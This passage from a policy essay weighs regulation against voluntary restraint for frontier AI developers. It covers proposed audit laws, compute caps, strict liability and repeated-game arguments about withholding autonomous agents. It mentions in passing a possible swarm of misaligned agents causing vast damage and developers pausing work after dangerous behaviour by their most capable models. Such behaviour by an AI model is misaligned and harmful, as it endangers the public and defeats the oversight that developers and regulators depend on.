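Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's statement. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but called for a federal law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also make developers wait before using a new model to help develop its successor, and let regulators block the training or release of models without adequate safeguards. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times Anthropic's self-imposed wait.

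David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would benefit from rules their smaller rivals could not afford to follow. He is right that a fixed cost is a greater burden on a small company. A $20 million audit that would be negligible for Anthropic would put many start-ups out of business. Exempting small models would reduce the problem, but people can download small models and remove their safeguards. Ya Libnan reported that there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

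These proposals concern how capable a model is and how carefully its developer handles it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre came closer to a rule for prediction-only products in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that systems combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy pose the great danger, and that developers should build what he calls tool AI instead. His term is broader than Karnofsky's because it could include an autonomous system that isn't general, such as one that only drives a car.

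Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes that governments track large amounts of computing power and cap how much anyone may use for an AI system. It treats hardware as a core tool of enforcement because advanced chips are physical objects that come from few suppliers, while software is easy to copy and move. The caps would have to be international, because a developer could escape a national cap by moving. Caps would limit how capable a model can become, but a model below the cap could still run in an agent loop.

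Liability rules would do more to distinguish agents from advisers. *Keep the Future Human* proposes strict, joint and several liability for anyone who trains or operates a highly capable, general and autonomous system. Victims would not have to prove negligence, and they could recover the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Ordinary law would still cover weaker systems, models trained with far less computing power than the cap allows, and passive systems that can't carry out complex tasks without a person's direct involvement.

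This resembles the charge in the two-firm game, and it would give a company a financial reason to sell advice. It works best for moderate losses. Suppose the profits in the game are in billions of dollars, and selling agents carries a 1% yearly chance of a $400 billion disaster. The expected harm is $4 billion, enough to make restricting the better choice whatever the rival does. But a firm with $150 billion in assets can't pay more than that, so its expected bill is $1.5 billion, and selling agents is again the better choice whatever the rival does. Developers themselves consider losses on this scale plausible. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A law could require insurance, but this would work only if insurers were willing to sell it.

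Aguirre expects that tool AI "would still be an enormous industry", and Bengio argues that countries would give up less by restricting agents if they had a good alternative. Both claims are about the whole economy. A single company that switched to tools before a law restricted agents would still face competitors selling agents.

### The case that restraint can hold

Companies compete repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation even without a charge. Suppose the two firms choose every quarter whether to restrict their products, and each does so only as long as the other always has. A firm that stops restricting earns a profit of 10 instead of 8 that quarter, then 5 instead of 8 every quarter after. Restraint is the better choice if the firm values profit next quarter at more than 40% of the same profit this quarter, and most companies value future profits far more than that.

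Mutual restraint requires each firm to notice quickly when another cheats. Limiting products to prediction is easier to monitor than slowing down training, because a training run can be secret, but rivals would find out if a company sold an agent to millions of people. With only a handful of developers at the frontier, each could also hold back without a formal agreement, which would lower the legal risk.

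Developers may also have more to lose from selling agents than the original numbers imply. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing, who see a prisoner's dilemma, have the payoffs wrong because racing increases the risk of disaster, may bring smaller rewards than expected, and makes opponents more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If developers come to see the game this way, they need reassurance that others will hold back more than they need punishment for racing.

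Employees can also pressure developers to show restraint, since skilled researchers are scarce and their employers have good reason to listen. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can't be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

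In 2026, OpenAI stopped work on its best models twice and shelved one it had been about to release, and Anthropic delayed a major training run days after going public. These decisions are also some evidence that developers can hold back under competition, because a simple reading of the prisoner's dilemma would not have predicted them.

### The case that it cannot

All of those delays were short, and each company kept selling its agents throughout. The companies were responding to dangerous behaviour by the most capable models. Such behaviour gives developers a motive to fix the models and then release them. Ordinary agents that book trains and fix code cause few visible disasters and bring in revenue every day, so the fear that stopped a training run gives developers little reason to withdraw these agents from sale.

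The repeated game also favors restraint more than the real market does. If a company gains lasting customers during its one quarter of selling agents alone, its payoff may never fall back to 5. Collective restraint also becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. If each of six developers is 90% likely to hold back, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is 53%. With 20 developers it is 12%. The two-firm game leaves out Chinese developers and people who download a free model and write code to run it in a loop.

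Restraint by the leader may speed up the race. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can set an example on safety, and that this encourages others to race as well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admits a tension, because his strategy works best for a company in the lead and being in the lead accelerates the field. A developer that withdrew its agents would probably lose revenue it needs to train leading models, so it would have less influence over the companies that kept selling agents.

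Anthropic's record suggests that a developer's unilateral restraint is unlikely to last. It held back a chatbot in 2022 and released it after a rival had released one. In 2023 it made an unconditional promise to pause, which it withdrew within three years. By November 2026 its chief executive, who has probably argued for voluntary restraint more than any other head of a leading developer, had concluded that "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."
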